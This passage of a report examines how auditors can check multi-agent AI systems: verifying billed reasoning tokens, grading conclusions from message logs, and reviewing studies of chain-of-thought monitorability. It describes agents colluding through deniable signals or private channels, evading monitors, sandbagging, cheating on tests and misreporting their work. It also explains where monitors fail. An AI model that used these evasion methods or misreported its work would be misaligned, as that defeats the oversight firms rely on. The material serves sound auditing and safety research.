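The obstacle is the time the provider needs to make the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one inference on a model with 7 billion parameters. According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for three versions of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, took 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens on an ordinary processor.

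Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a model with 32 billion parameters, which is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM took on a smaller one. Some of the improvement comes from better hardware, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. At that rate, proving 8,000 reasoning tokens would take two to three minutes, if the time per token stayed the same for such a long text. That is too slow for every request but could be acceptable for an occasional audit.

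Some published estimates are far more pessimistic. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens, because proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes 803 seconds. But Sable's figure for zkLLM works out to about 0.39 seconds per token, which suggests that one 803-second pass covers about 2,000 tokens. If so, the 18-day estimate wrongly counts a full pass for every token.

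Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a sampled path through the network for an auditor to check. It is fast because it doesn't prove every step, so the auditor would need repeated samples to gain confidence.

#### Third-party re-execution

An auditor with a copy of the model can rerun a request. If the auditor has only the prompt, it can compare the billed token count with the usual range for that prompt. If it also has the recorded reasoning, it can check whether the model would plausibly have generated each token. A rerun may produce different output because sampling is random and because of small numerical differences between machines. *DiFR* is about verifying inference despite such numerical differences.

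Any firm that rents an open-weight model can use this method now by running the same model on its own machines. For closed models, Artola Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the European Union's AI Act, which lets market surveillance authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems when other checks prove insufficient. A customer with a billing dispute can't invoke this power.

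Attestation, proofs and re-execution can expose padding only if they cover the entire input, including any instructions the provider added. Even then, they can't show how much reasoning the task needed. An exact token count also doesn't reveal the content of the reasoning. Of these methods, only re-execution with the recorded reasoning gives an outsider the text.

#### Pricing by character or by task

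A provider has no reason to split "Morocco" into three tokens if it charges for seven characters either way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the statistical auditor, shows that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to inflate the token count. At roughly four characters per token, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters. The provider's margin would vary from token to token, but the paper gives a way to keep the average margin unchanged.

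Pricing by character works only for text the customer can read. A customer can't count the characters or tokens in hidden reasoning, and padding it would still increase the bill.

A fixed price per task would remove the provider's incentive to inflate reasoning. But the provider would then profit from having the model reason too little or from using a cheaper one, so the customer would need an acceptance test, such as a set of software tests. Fixed prices suit routine work better than open-ended research, where the provider would have to charge extra for the risk of a very long run.

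### What a customer can do today

The most useful step is to keep the records that a firm should secure before any run, along with each request's output cap and its start and finish times. The firm can then check four things:

- The reasoning count is no higher than the output count, if the provider includes reasoning in output, and the output is within the cap.
- The number of calls in the firm's own log matches the number on the bill, with no duplicates.
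- The counts multiplied by the listed prices equal the charge.
- The output count divided by the response time gives a believable speed.

A failed check is good reason to ask the provider for an explanation. Passing shows only that the numbers are consistent with each other, and a dishonest provider could make them consistent.

The firm can also send a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, with the same model and settings, and see whether the reasoning counts rise. It needs many repeats because reasoning length varies even when the prompt doesn't. A common rule of thumb for the number of requests needed in each period is

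*n* ≈ 16 × (*c* ÷ *d*)²

where *c* is the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean and *d* is the rise the firm wants to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the firm needs about 400 requests per period to detect a 20 per cent rise, or 64 to detect a 50 per cent rise.

A rise in billed reasoning tokens could come from a model update or a changed default instead of inflation. Steady counts don't rule out inflation, because it may have begun before the first measurement, or the provider may recognise the test prompts and report those correctly. Mixing new prompts of similar difficulty with the fixed ones makes the tests harder to recognise.

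Outlier tests compare each count with those for similar tasks and flag the extremes. They are good at finding isolated faults, but a high count may just mean a hard problem. They also miss uniform inflation, since adding 20 per cent to every count makes no single request stand out. In a multi-agent system, the firm should test individual calls where it can. If the provider pools usage, as in OpenAI's multi-agent beta, the total can hide one worker's inflated count.

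## What messages and usage records can and cannot establish

A traffic auditor has to judge conduct from the messages, tool logs, outputs and usage records. These can prove a good deal about what the agents told each other and did, but they are much weaker evidence of why the agents did it. A token count, even if verified, is no evidence of what an agent was trying to do.

### The audit of one run

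For example, a firm asks a team of agents to recommend one of three suppliers. The orchestrator gives each of three workers a job, and the firm's own software keeps a readable copy of every message.

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Orchestrator to worker 1 | Put the unit prices, shipping costs and return costs of suppliers A, B and C in the shared file |
| 10:09 | Worker 1 to orchestrator | The file is ready; A has the lowest unit price, at $42 |
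| 10:10 | Orchestrator to worker 2 | Look up all three suppliers in the safety register |
| 10:11–10:13 | Worker 2's tool log | Two searches of the register, one for A and one for B |
| 10:14 | Worker 2 to orchestrator | Looked up all three and found no problems |
| 10:14 | Worker 2's usage record | 9,000 reasoning tokens; similar jobs usually take about 1,500 |
| 10:15 | Orchestrator to worker 3 | Which supplier is cheapest over a year? |
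| 10:17 | Worker 3 to orchestrator | A is cheapest, then B, then C |
| 10:18 | Final answer | Buy from B |

The auditor starts by building this timeline. Linking identifiers, where the records have them, are a safer guide to the order of events than clock times, because the clocks on different machines may disagree. The timeline should show when each agent received a message as well as when the sender wrote it, because an agent is not at fault for ignoring a message it had not yet received. OpenAI's multi-agent beta, for example, can queue a message for a busy agent.

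Reading the whole run is also important. *LH-Deception* simulated a worker and its supervisor over many tasks, with a separate auditor that reviewed the full record. Across 11 models, the auditor found "chains of deception" that checks of single turns would miss.

The auditor then lists the factual claims in the messages and compares them with the tool logs and files. Worker 2 reported three lookups, but the log records only two. Before calling this a contradiction, the auditor should confirm that the log covers every way Worker 2 could access the register, including any search tool that the provider runs.

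Claims that affect how agents divide work or resources deserve the closest checking. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that scheduled meetings, assigned software jobs and transferred hospital patients. They report that verifying such claims, instead of trusting the agent that made them, significantly reduced the harm that colluding agents could do by spreading misinformation.

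The next task is to trace each result to its source. The $42 price should lead back from worker 1's message to the shared file, and then to the supplier's price list. If the listed price is $47, worker 1 introduced the error, and any agent that used the figure later only repeated it.

Tracing also stops an auditor from mistaking repetition for corroboration. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, several agents spread the same false claim that a colleague was unavailable. The more agents repeated it, the more widely the others believed it. An auditor who counted five matching messages as five independent sources would make the same mistake.

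The last comparison is between effort and output. Worker 2 used six times the usual amount of reasoning to make two searches and write one line. The orchestrator's final answer needs a similar check because the orchestrator recommended B straight after worker 3 named A as the cheapest, and no message contains a reason.

### Three grades of conclusion

The findings from this audit differ greatly in strength, and a report should grade them accordingly.

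| Grade | What belongs in it | In the supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Established | What the agents communicated, who assigned the work, and where a claim contradicts a log | The orchestrator asked for three lookups; worker 2 reported three and made two |
| Plausible | An unusual effort, or a change of plan that no message explains | Worker 2 ran into some difficulty; the orchestrator had a reason for choosing B that it did not pass on |
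| Undecided | An agent's aim, what it knew but omitted, the options it rejected, and whether it reached a right answer by a sound route | Whether worker 2 meant to mislead; why the orchestrator chose B; whether worker 3 did the sums |

The top grade still depends on complete and authentic records, and it can't include the content of encrypted messages.

Worker 2's message shows why the bottom grade is necessary. The worker may have planned three searches and mistaken the plan for finished work. It may have lost track after the software compressed its earlier context. Or it may have skipped the third search and decided to cover this up. The message and log fit all three explanations, so the auditor can tell that the statement is false but not whether the worker lied.

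Questioning the worker afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because its reply would be another message and might be no more accurate than the original.

### One message, two routes

The auditor's difficulty is clearest when nothing in the traffic is wrong. Worker 3's full message has 40 words:

> Supplier A is the cheapest choice for the coming year. I compared unit prices, shipping and expected returns for all three suppliers, using the figures in the shared file. Supplier B comes second, and supplier C costs the most overall.

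The file gives these costs per unit:

| Supplier | Price | Shipping | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $42 | $3 | $1 | $46 |
| B | $44 | $2 | $1 | $47 |
| C | $43 | $5 | $2 | $50 |

In one possible reasoning trace, the worker adds up the three costs for each supplier, gets $46, $47 and $50, and ranks the suppliers by total. In the other, the worker notices that A has the lowest price, adds nothing up, and leaves the suppliers in the order the file lists them, a guess that happens to be right.

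Both traces end in the same message, whose second sentence is true only after the first trace. No log can show whether the worker compared the figures, because they were already in its context and comparing them needed no tool call. The difference would still matter to the firm, because a worker that guesses will fail when the cheapest supplier is no longer at the top of the list.

Mutual information, which Tran and Kiela used to compare single agents with teams, describes in general terms what the auditor is missing. Let *X* be the property in question, *M* the messages and *R* the reasoning. *I*(*X*; *M*) is how much the messages reveal about *X*, in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers.

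If half of all workers in this position reason soundly, half guess, and all of them send this message, then *I*(*X*; *M*) is 0 bits. If the traces always show whether a worker reasoned soundly or guessed, *I*(*X*; *R*) is 1 bit.

An auditor who has both the messages and the reasoning can never have less information than one who has only the messages:

*I*(*X*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*, *R*)

This follows from splitting the right-hand side into two parts:

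*I*(*X*; *M*, *R*) = *I*(*X*; *M*) + *I*(*X*; *R* | *M*)

The last term is what the reasoning adds for someone who has already read the messages, and it can't be negative.

It is tempting to go further and claim that the reasoning alone always reveals at least as much as the messages:

*I*(*X*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *R*)

This follows from the data processing inequality if *X* affects the messages only through the written reasoning, but that assumption may be false. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) model a system in which the prompt can influence the output directly as well as through the reasoning.

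Worker 1's message could reveal something that its reasoning does not. Suppose the worker is equally likely to have been given last year's price list or this year's, and its reasoning in either case is "copy A's price into the message". The message gives $42 with one list and $45 with the other, so an auditor can tell which list the worker had (one bit of information) from the message but not from the reasoning. An auditor who gains access to the reasoning should therefore keep reading the messages.

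These inequalities describe an ideal reader. Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reading the reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy, compared with reading the prompt alone. With *P* for the prompt, and with information measured using natural logarithms,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × *I*(*X*; *R* | *P*))

If the reasoning adds 0.005 units of information, for example, even a perfect monitor can gain at most 10 percentage points. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a real monitor may gain nothing. It can misread the reasoning, or understand it and still misjudge the property, and a misleading justification in the text can make its verdict worse.

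A model can also need its written reasoning to reach an answer without that reasoning revealing what the auditor wants to know. Anwar and colleagues show this in theory, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in experiments where the model needed its written reasoning. Access to the reasoning would help a traffic auditor with many of the undecided questions, but it wouldn't guarantee answers.

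### Token counts and timing as clues

A usage record gives the auditor one fact about the hidden reasoning, its length. Let *U* be the reasoning-token count. If it is accurate, it depends only on the reasoning, so

*I*(*X*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*, *U*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*, *R*)

The count may therefore add something to the messages, but it can't add more than the reasoning itself would.

In practice, the reasoning-token count often adds little, because it is hard to say what length is normal. Among the maths problems that Wang and colleagues collected, about a fifth took fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens and another fifth took more than 10,000. The visible text is a poor guide to this difference, since a simple predictor that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer came within a third of the true count for just 27 per cent of the maths problems. Long reasoning behind a short reply is therefore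 not suspicious in itself.

A sudden rise is more informative when the job, model and settings haven't changed. Worker 2's 9,000 tokens might mean that it found conflicting entries in the register or reconsidered its plan. They might also mean that it was working out how to get round a restriction or how to word a misleading reply. Innocent explanations include:

- a harder case than usual, such as a supplier with several registered names;
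- a long or badly formatted tool result;
- a vague instruction from the orchestrator;
- a model update or a changed default effort setting;
- a usage record that pools several agents;
- chance.

The auditor can narrow down the possible causes by looking at what the worker received just before its count rose. If other workers' counts also rose after they read the same page, the page is the likely cause. If every agent's count rose on the same day, an update is more likely. Repeating the call with the same input shows how much the count varies by chance.

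Searching a large run for unusual counts will also produce false leads. Among 300 ordinary calls, about three will fall in the top 1 per cent of the normal range. A high count is a good reason to read the messages around it closely, but it does not establish misconduct.

Low counts are ambiguous too. If worker 3 had used only 20 reasoning tokens, it probably wouldn't have written out the sums, but it might still have compared the costs correctly inside the network.

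Comparing a call's duration with its token count helps to separate reasoning from waiting, which duration alone can't do. If a model generates 75 tokens a second, 9,000 tokens take two minutes. If a two-minute call produced only 1,500 tokens, generating them took about 20 seconds, and the other 100 seconds went to something else, perhaps waiting in a queue or for a tool.

The order of events can be much stronger evidence than the length of a delay. If a worker reports at 10:14 that all the tests have passed, but the tests finish at 10:16, the worker could not have known the result when it wrote the report. Once the auditor has ruled out a clock error and an earlier run of the tests, they can establish that the report contradicts the records without guessing what the worker was thinking.

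### Agents that find partners in public

Secret agreement between agents is the hardest conduct to detect by auditing traffic, because the agents have a reason to keep the evidence out of their messages. It matters most in systems that rely on agents to check each other's work, since colluding agents can defeat those checks. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) cites that year's incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as a real case of this.

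In their own October study, they examined how agents could begin to collude without already knowing their partners. They put three, five or seven agents in a simulated workplace channel to discuss a software project. Two were "schemers" with a secret goal of finding each other. The schemers knew only that anywhere from none to all of the others might share their role. The remaining agents had instructions to do their work and report suspicious behaviour.

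Each trial lasted up to 15 rounds. In each round, every agent posted one public message and could update its private notes. At any point, a schemer could privately name a partner or declare that there was none, but it could do this only once and could not undo it. A trial succeeded if the two schemers named each other. The researchers ran 30 trials for each model and group size, with and without advice to use vague, deniable signals.

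| Model | Advice on signalling | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70.0% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 90.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Both schemers guess at random | – | 25.0% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

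Without advice, only Gemini found a method that worked. The schemers put cues into ordinary discussion of the project and took another agent's response as evidence that it was a partner. The researchers learned this from the schemers' private notes, which an auditor of message traffic would not have. No ordinary agent reported a schemer in any trial.

The researchers then gave the public messages to monitors built on three model families. Some monitors scored each message alone, some kept notes as the conversation went on, and some read the full transcript at the end. In the unadvised Gemini trials, monitors caught 17 to 45 per cent of successful pairs of schemers when allowed to wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary agents. A pair counted as caught if the monitor flagged either schemer.

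The monitors that read the full transcript are the closest equivalent to a traffic auditor. When the schemers had no advice on signalling, a monitor built on Gemini caught 22 per cent and one built on Claude caught 38 per cent. When the schemers had advice, the same monitors caught 82 and 78 per cent, so the signals that Gemini devised for itself were harder to detect. Telling the monitors what kinds of strategy to look for raised the range for the unadvised trials only to 27–54 per cent.

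Even a monitor with the better rates would be hard to use. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest agents and its errors are independent, about 30 per cent of runs with seven honest agents will contain a false alarm. Suppose one run in 100 contains a colluding pair and the monitor catches 45 per cent of these pairs. In 1,000 runs, it would flag four or five colluding teams and about 300 honest ones.

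The study measures whether models can find partners, not how often they would choose to, because the schemers had instructions to do so. All three models have newer successors, and the researchers regard comparisons between model families as snapshots.

A second experiment in the paper separates failing to notice a signal from failing to act on it. One agent proposed to another that they take points from a third, while a monitor read the proposal and could impose a penalty. In their written reasoning, the monitors recognised vague proposals as attempts to collude 81 to 99 per cent of the time, yet they penalised them less than direct ones. When they held back, the reason they gave was that the wording was deniable.

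Kaushik and colleagues describe the gap with two thresholds. If *E* is the strength of the evidence in a message, *c* the level at which a partner will act and *d* the level at which a monitor will, the message serves the colluders when

*c* ≤ *E* < *d*

An auditor can close the gap by lowering *d*, but would then accuse more agents whose messages were innocent. Grading the conclusions is better because the auditor can report a suspicious exchange as plausible without treating it as proved.

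Lowering the threshold wouldn't have been enough in the workplace channel, because many of the monitors could barely tell scheming agents from innocent ones at any threshold. The monitors' AUROC for the unadvised Gemini trials was between 0.52 and 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random scheming agent higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### What silence is worth

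Colluding agents sometimes say nothing that would help an auditor. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) built committees of three to eight agents, mostly using the small open model Qwen3-14B. Each committee discussed a case in public for four rounds, then voted between a fair option and one that the evidence did not support. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to push the unsupported option without attracting notice. When a committee had more than one of these members, they also shared a private channel that the monitors couldn't read.

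In 57 per cent of these attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the unsupported option before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from every member's public position in every round caught none of these silent attempts and 5 per cent of attempts overall, with false alarms limited to 1 per cent. Only a probe of the models' internal activations, which a traffic auditor can't access, caught most of the silent attempts.

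Most of the silent attempts failed, and only 19 per cent of successful attempts were silent. Colluders who want to change a group's decision usually have to make arguments that an auditor can read. But agents who agree to approve each other's work, or to keep quiet about a fault, may not have to persuade anyone else.

Knowing the outcome helps detect collusion, but it can also make detection look easier than it is. Two language models that judged the public conversation had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Honest committees rarely chose the unsupported option, so the votes themselves revealed the collusion. In a second task, honest review boards sometimes approved faulty code too, so a bad decision did not prove a secret agreement. A rule based only on approving votes caught 15 per cent of the collusion at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

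Message statistics have a similar weakness. A simple classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.883. When Mohsin and Rahman compared colluders with agents that had received the same secret instructions and refused, the AUROC fell to 0.542. Unusual traffic may therefore indicate that an agent received unusual instructions, but not that it followed them. The experiment didn't test reasoning-token counts because the researchers had turned off the model's reasoning mode.

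A message can prove that an agent said something, but the absence of a message proves little about what the agents intended or agreed. The colluders' private channel would have been valuable to an auditor who could read it, so auditors should list every channel in their report and say which ones they could read. If they find no agreement in those messages, they can report that, but they can't conclude that the agents did not collude.

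### Coordination that shows in the traffic

Traffic audits can still be useful because agents often coordinate openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which an analyst model read the game logs and scored the sellers' conduct for illegality. Grok 4 scored at least seven out of ten in 75 per cent of its games. In one game, it drew up a scheme for the sellers to take turns, told others what prices to ask and told one seller to sit out. The exact percentages deserve caution because the models date from 2025 and the analyst, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the models tested. A traffic auditor can still quote instructions like those Grok 4 gave the other sellers as evidence.

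Mohsin and Rahman also tried their methods on conversations from another study, in which agents had colluded openly without instructions to do so. A classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, while their activation probe did no better than chance. When agents state their agreement in their messages, a simple text search can beat a more sophisticated method.

Reading actions alongside messages can reveal more than reading messages alone. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a private channel but no instruction to collude. They measured whether the pair's choices benefited the pair more than the rest of the team, and a language model scored the conversation for collusion from 0 to 5. The pair's advantage increased with 11 of the 19 models, but the conversation score rose by a point or more with only 2. The increase with 11 models is weak evidence of hidden collusion,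 since about half the models would show some increase by chance, but the experiment does show that the two measures can disagree.

Agents' messages can also show collusion that their actions don't. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", where agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. An auditor who finds such a plan has established that the agents discussed colluding, but needs to check the tool logs before reporting that they colluded.

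Sometimes agents' actions show that they broke a rule, even though their messages never mention it. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked computer programs and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after receiving its partner's complete log, which ran to at least 2,000 characters. The channel allowed two rounds of 200 characters, so no log could fit and every acceptance broke the rules. The agents accepted anyway, because accepting usually earned a higher reward.

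Cahyono selected 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, in which both agents had accepted each other's work at least twice. Only 9 of these began with an explicit agreement in the chat. An auditor who searched for agreements would have missed the other 36, but one who compared the verdicts with the length of the messages could have proved a breach in all 45.

The traffic would still not have shown the agents' intentions. They might have been protecting each other, or each might have decided separately that a summary was good enough when they could not follow the rule. Cahyono tested this by removing the character limit and planting faulty work. Agents that had been accepting summaries then read the full logs and approved only 2 of 135 faulty programs, which suggests that they had not been intent on approving bad work.

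## How much more an auditor learns by reading the reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning usually catches far more than one that sees only its actions and answers. OpenAI found this in almost every setting it tested in 2025. But the advantage depends on the model writing down what mattered to its decision, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its newest model was less likely to do so.

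### OpenAI's three families of test

The main evidence is *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 study summarised in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The study has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, a monitor, usually another language model, reads a record of one model's work and predicts whether the work had a particular property. Monitorability is how well the monitor can do this.

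| Family | Set-up | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change one thing in the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the model's behaviour changes | Evidence that the change influenced the model |
| Process | Experts list the few valid routes to a correct answer | The steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Researchers can measure a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task | Signs of that property in the reasoning or actions |

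Some of the properties are misconduct, such as lying or gaming a score, and others are harmless, such as using one theorem instead of another. A process test comes closest to the undecided question of whether worker 3 in the supplier run added up the costs or guessed.

OpenAI gave the monitors either the reasoning, the actions and outputs, or everything. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's later, more exact definitions, in which the action-only monitor receives the model's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results, and the reasoning-only monitor receives the inputs and the reasoning.

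### The g-mean² score

A monitor could catch every bad run by flagging all runs, so the score also has to penalise false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives OpenAI's measure as

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero and so scores zero. One that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25 on average, the highest average score possible by guessing.

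Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks answer B 20 per cent of the time without a hint and 80 per cent with one. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it must have caused at least 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent, of the B answers given with it. A monitor that attributes at least 75 per cent of those answers to the hint has a sensitivity of 100 per cent. One that attributes 60 per cent has a sensitivity of 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 80 per cent.

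Process tests have no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, because every correct answer should have followed one of the listed routes. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of OpenAI's evaluations, therefore reports only sensitivity for these tests.

### What the monitors caught

Monitors that read the reasoning were "substantially more effective" in nearly every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI describes most frontier models of the time as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. The clearest exception was Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. Monitorability there was very low, so an auditor can't assume that the advantage extends to every kind of conduct.

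Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor, so an auditor may learn less from a model run at a lower effort setting. OpenAI found that it could often replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort, which reduced capability slightly and made monitoring much easier. It calls the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

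Monitorability depends on more than the length of the reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with a version that generates text by diffusion. The diffusion model wrote less reasoning in every evaluation, but its monitorability was similar.

Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, and the gains came faster when it could read the reasoning. This suggests that a firm can't fully make up for missing reasoning by paying for a more careful reading of the actions.

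Questioning a model afterwards gave a similar result. OpenAI asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, while the model still had its original reasoning in context. Monitors improved most when they could read the reasoning behind the reply, and less when they had only the reply, which is all a traffic auditor gets from questioning a worker. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to users.

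### How closely the tests match a traffic audit

The action-only monitor is the closest tested equivalent of a traffic auditor, but the two differ in several ways that affect how far the results apply to traffic auditing.

The monitor has some advantages over a traffic auditor. It receives the model's inputs and tool results in full, while the auditor may find that the instructions are encrypted or that the provider ran the tools. The monitor's instructions also name what the test is about, such as a hint, while an auditor who examines a real run may have no particular misconduct in mind.

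The traffic auditor has evidence that the monitor lacks, such as usage records and the messages of several agents. OpenAI's tests cover one model at a time, so they don't measure how much comparing agents helps.

The tests therefore support the conclusion that access to reasoning usually improves detection by a large margin, but they don't provide a detection rate that an auditor can apply to a team of agents.

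### Weaknesses in the suite

Only some of the tests are about misconduct. An intervention test shows whether a model acknowledges something that influenced it, and a process test shows whether it writes out its steps. Outcome-property tests come closest to an auditor's concerns, but they are hard to build and may produce nothing to detect. The DiffusionGemma study could use only one publicly released outcome-property dataset, and the model did not misbehave on it.

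Misconduct is also difficult to label correctly. OpenAI's suite includes coding tasks that are supposed to be impossible without cheating. If a model finds an honest solution that the designers missed, the test will label it as cheating and count a monitor's correct decision to clear the model as an error.

Scores for different models may not be comparable either, because an intervention test uses only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answers, and those questions differ from model to model.

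*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises a more basic problem. The score uses observed outcomes, but whether the hint caused an answer depends on what the same run would have produced without it, which nobody can observe. The paper's definition of a caused outcome also leaves out cases where the hint influences the reasoning without changing the answer. These cases can matter in an audit. If someone slips worker 3 an instruction to favour supplier A, the firm would want to know about it even if A is the cheapest anyway.

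OpenAI acknowledges that the tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that the results may not carry over to misconduct in real use. The suite also produces fewer bad runs to study as models behave better in the tests.

### OpenAI's correction for noise

In April 2026 OpenAI released part of the suite and corrected a statistical fault in the intervention tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that the original study kept every question where the hint appeared to have a positive effect. Because a model's answers vary by chance, about half the questions will show a small apparent positive effect even if the hint does nothing, and the monitor will be marked wrong for missing an influence that never existed.

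Keeping only the large effects doesn't solve the problem if researchers use the same answers to choose the questions and to score them. The questions that pass will tend to be the ones where chance exaggerated the effect.

The correction separates the two jobs. For each question, OpenAI samples 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, and randomly divides each set into 18 and 12. It uses the 18 to decide whether to keep the question, which requires

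*TE* > 1.96 × *SE*

Here *TE* is the total effect, the difference between the two rates, and *SE* is its standard error. If the model picks B in 3 of 18 answers without the hint and 9 of 18 with it, the question passes. If the model picks B in 4 answers without the hint instead of 3, the question fails. For a question that passes, OpenAI calculates the score from the 12 remaining answers in each set, provided they also show a positive effect.

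The change removed one alarming result. On a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, monitorability had appeared to fall during a long training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model was mostly not sandbagging in the later stages, so there was little for a monitor to detect. After the change, fewer than 10 per cent of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few for OpenAI to report a score.

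OpenAI used the new method for the results it added to earlier system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Another developer has since adopted the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same two-stage process with 30 answers per arm.

### What a clean report is worth

To see what a difference in detection means for a firm, suppose one run in 100 is bad. One monitor reads only the messages and catches 20 per cent of bad runs, while another reads the reasoning and catches 80 per cent. Both wrongly flag 2 per cent of good runs. These rates are invented, but the method works with other rates.

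| In 10,000 runs | Message reader | Reasoning reader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Bad runs missed | 80 | 20 |
| Good runs flagged | 198 | 198 |
| Runs with no flag | 9,782 | 9,722 |
| Chance that a run with no flag is bad | 0.82% | 0.21% |
| Chance that a flagged run is bad | 9% | 29% |

Before the audit, the chance that a run is bad is 1 per cent. If the message reader doesn't flag the run, that chance falls to 0.82 per cent (80 ÷ 9,782), so the firm has learned very little. If the reasoning reader doesn't flag it, the chance falls to 0.21 per cent (20 ÷ 9,722).

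In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

risk after a clean report = *b*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

When the message reader reports a run as clean, the risk that it was bad is under 1 per cent, almost entirely because bad runs were rare to begin with. If one run in ten were bad, that risk would be 8.3 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the reasoning reader.

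Repeating the audit may not help. If a worker's messages contain no trace of its misconduct, an auditor who reads them again will still miss it.

The message reader's flags are more useful than its clean reports. A flag raises the estimated risk from 1 to 9 per cent, which is enough to justify a closer look. Flagging runs at random would leave the estimate at 1 per cent, yet it earns a higher g-mean² (0.25) than the message reader does (0.20 × 0.98, or 0.196). The score is designed to compare how well monitors detect a property. An auditor who wants to know what a flag or a clean report means should ask separately for the two rates that are multiplied to give the score.

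### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reading the reasoning helps an auditor only if the reasoning contains the relevant facts. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Monitorability is a narrower requirement, because a monitor only has to be able to predict the property it is checking for.

Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the rest. In the supplier run, worker 3 might write only "46, 47, 50, so A". An auditor with the price file could reconstruct the additions and see that the worker had compared the totals.

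Monitoring can fail because the model left out something important (a failure of faithfulness) or because the monitor can't understand what the model wrote (a failure of legibility). OpenAI prefers to measure monitorability because complete faithfulness is more than a monitor needs and may be impossible to test. An auditor can therefore rely on the reasoning for some questions but not others. For example, a monitor that is good at detecting cheating on code may still be poor at detecting flattery.

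### Whether models can control their reasoning

Reasoning would be much weaker evidence if a model could rewrite it at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measures this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding a certain word. Controllability is the share of attempts in which the model's reasoning follows the instruction.

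OpenAI tested 13 models and reported that current frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent on controlling their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, perhaps because OpenAI's range left out older models. The models scored much higher on controlling their final output, from 37.8 to 69.3 per cent.

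The models often flagged their own failures. When instructed to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

Larger models had better control, but control was worse when models reasoned for longer or had more reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised the score by at most four percentage points.

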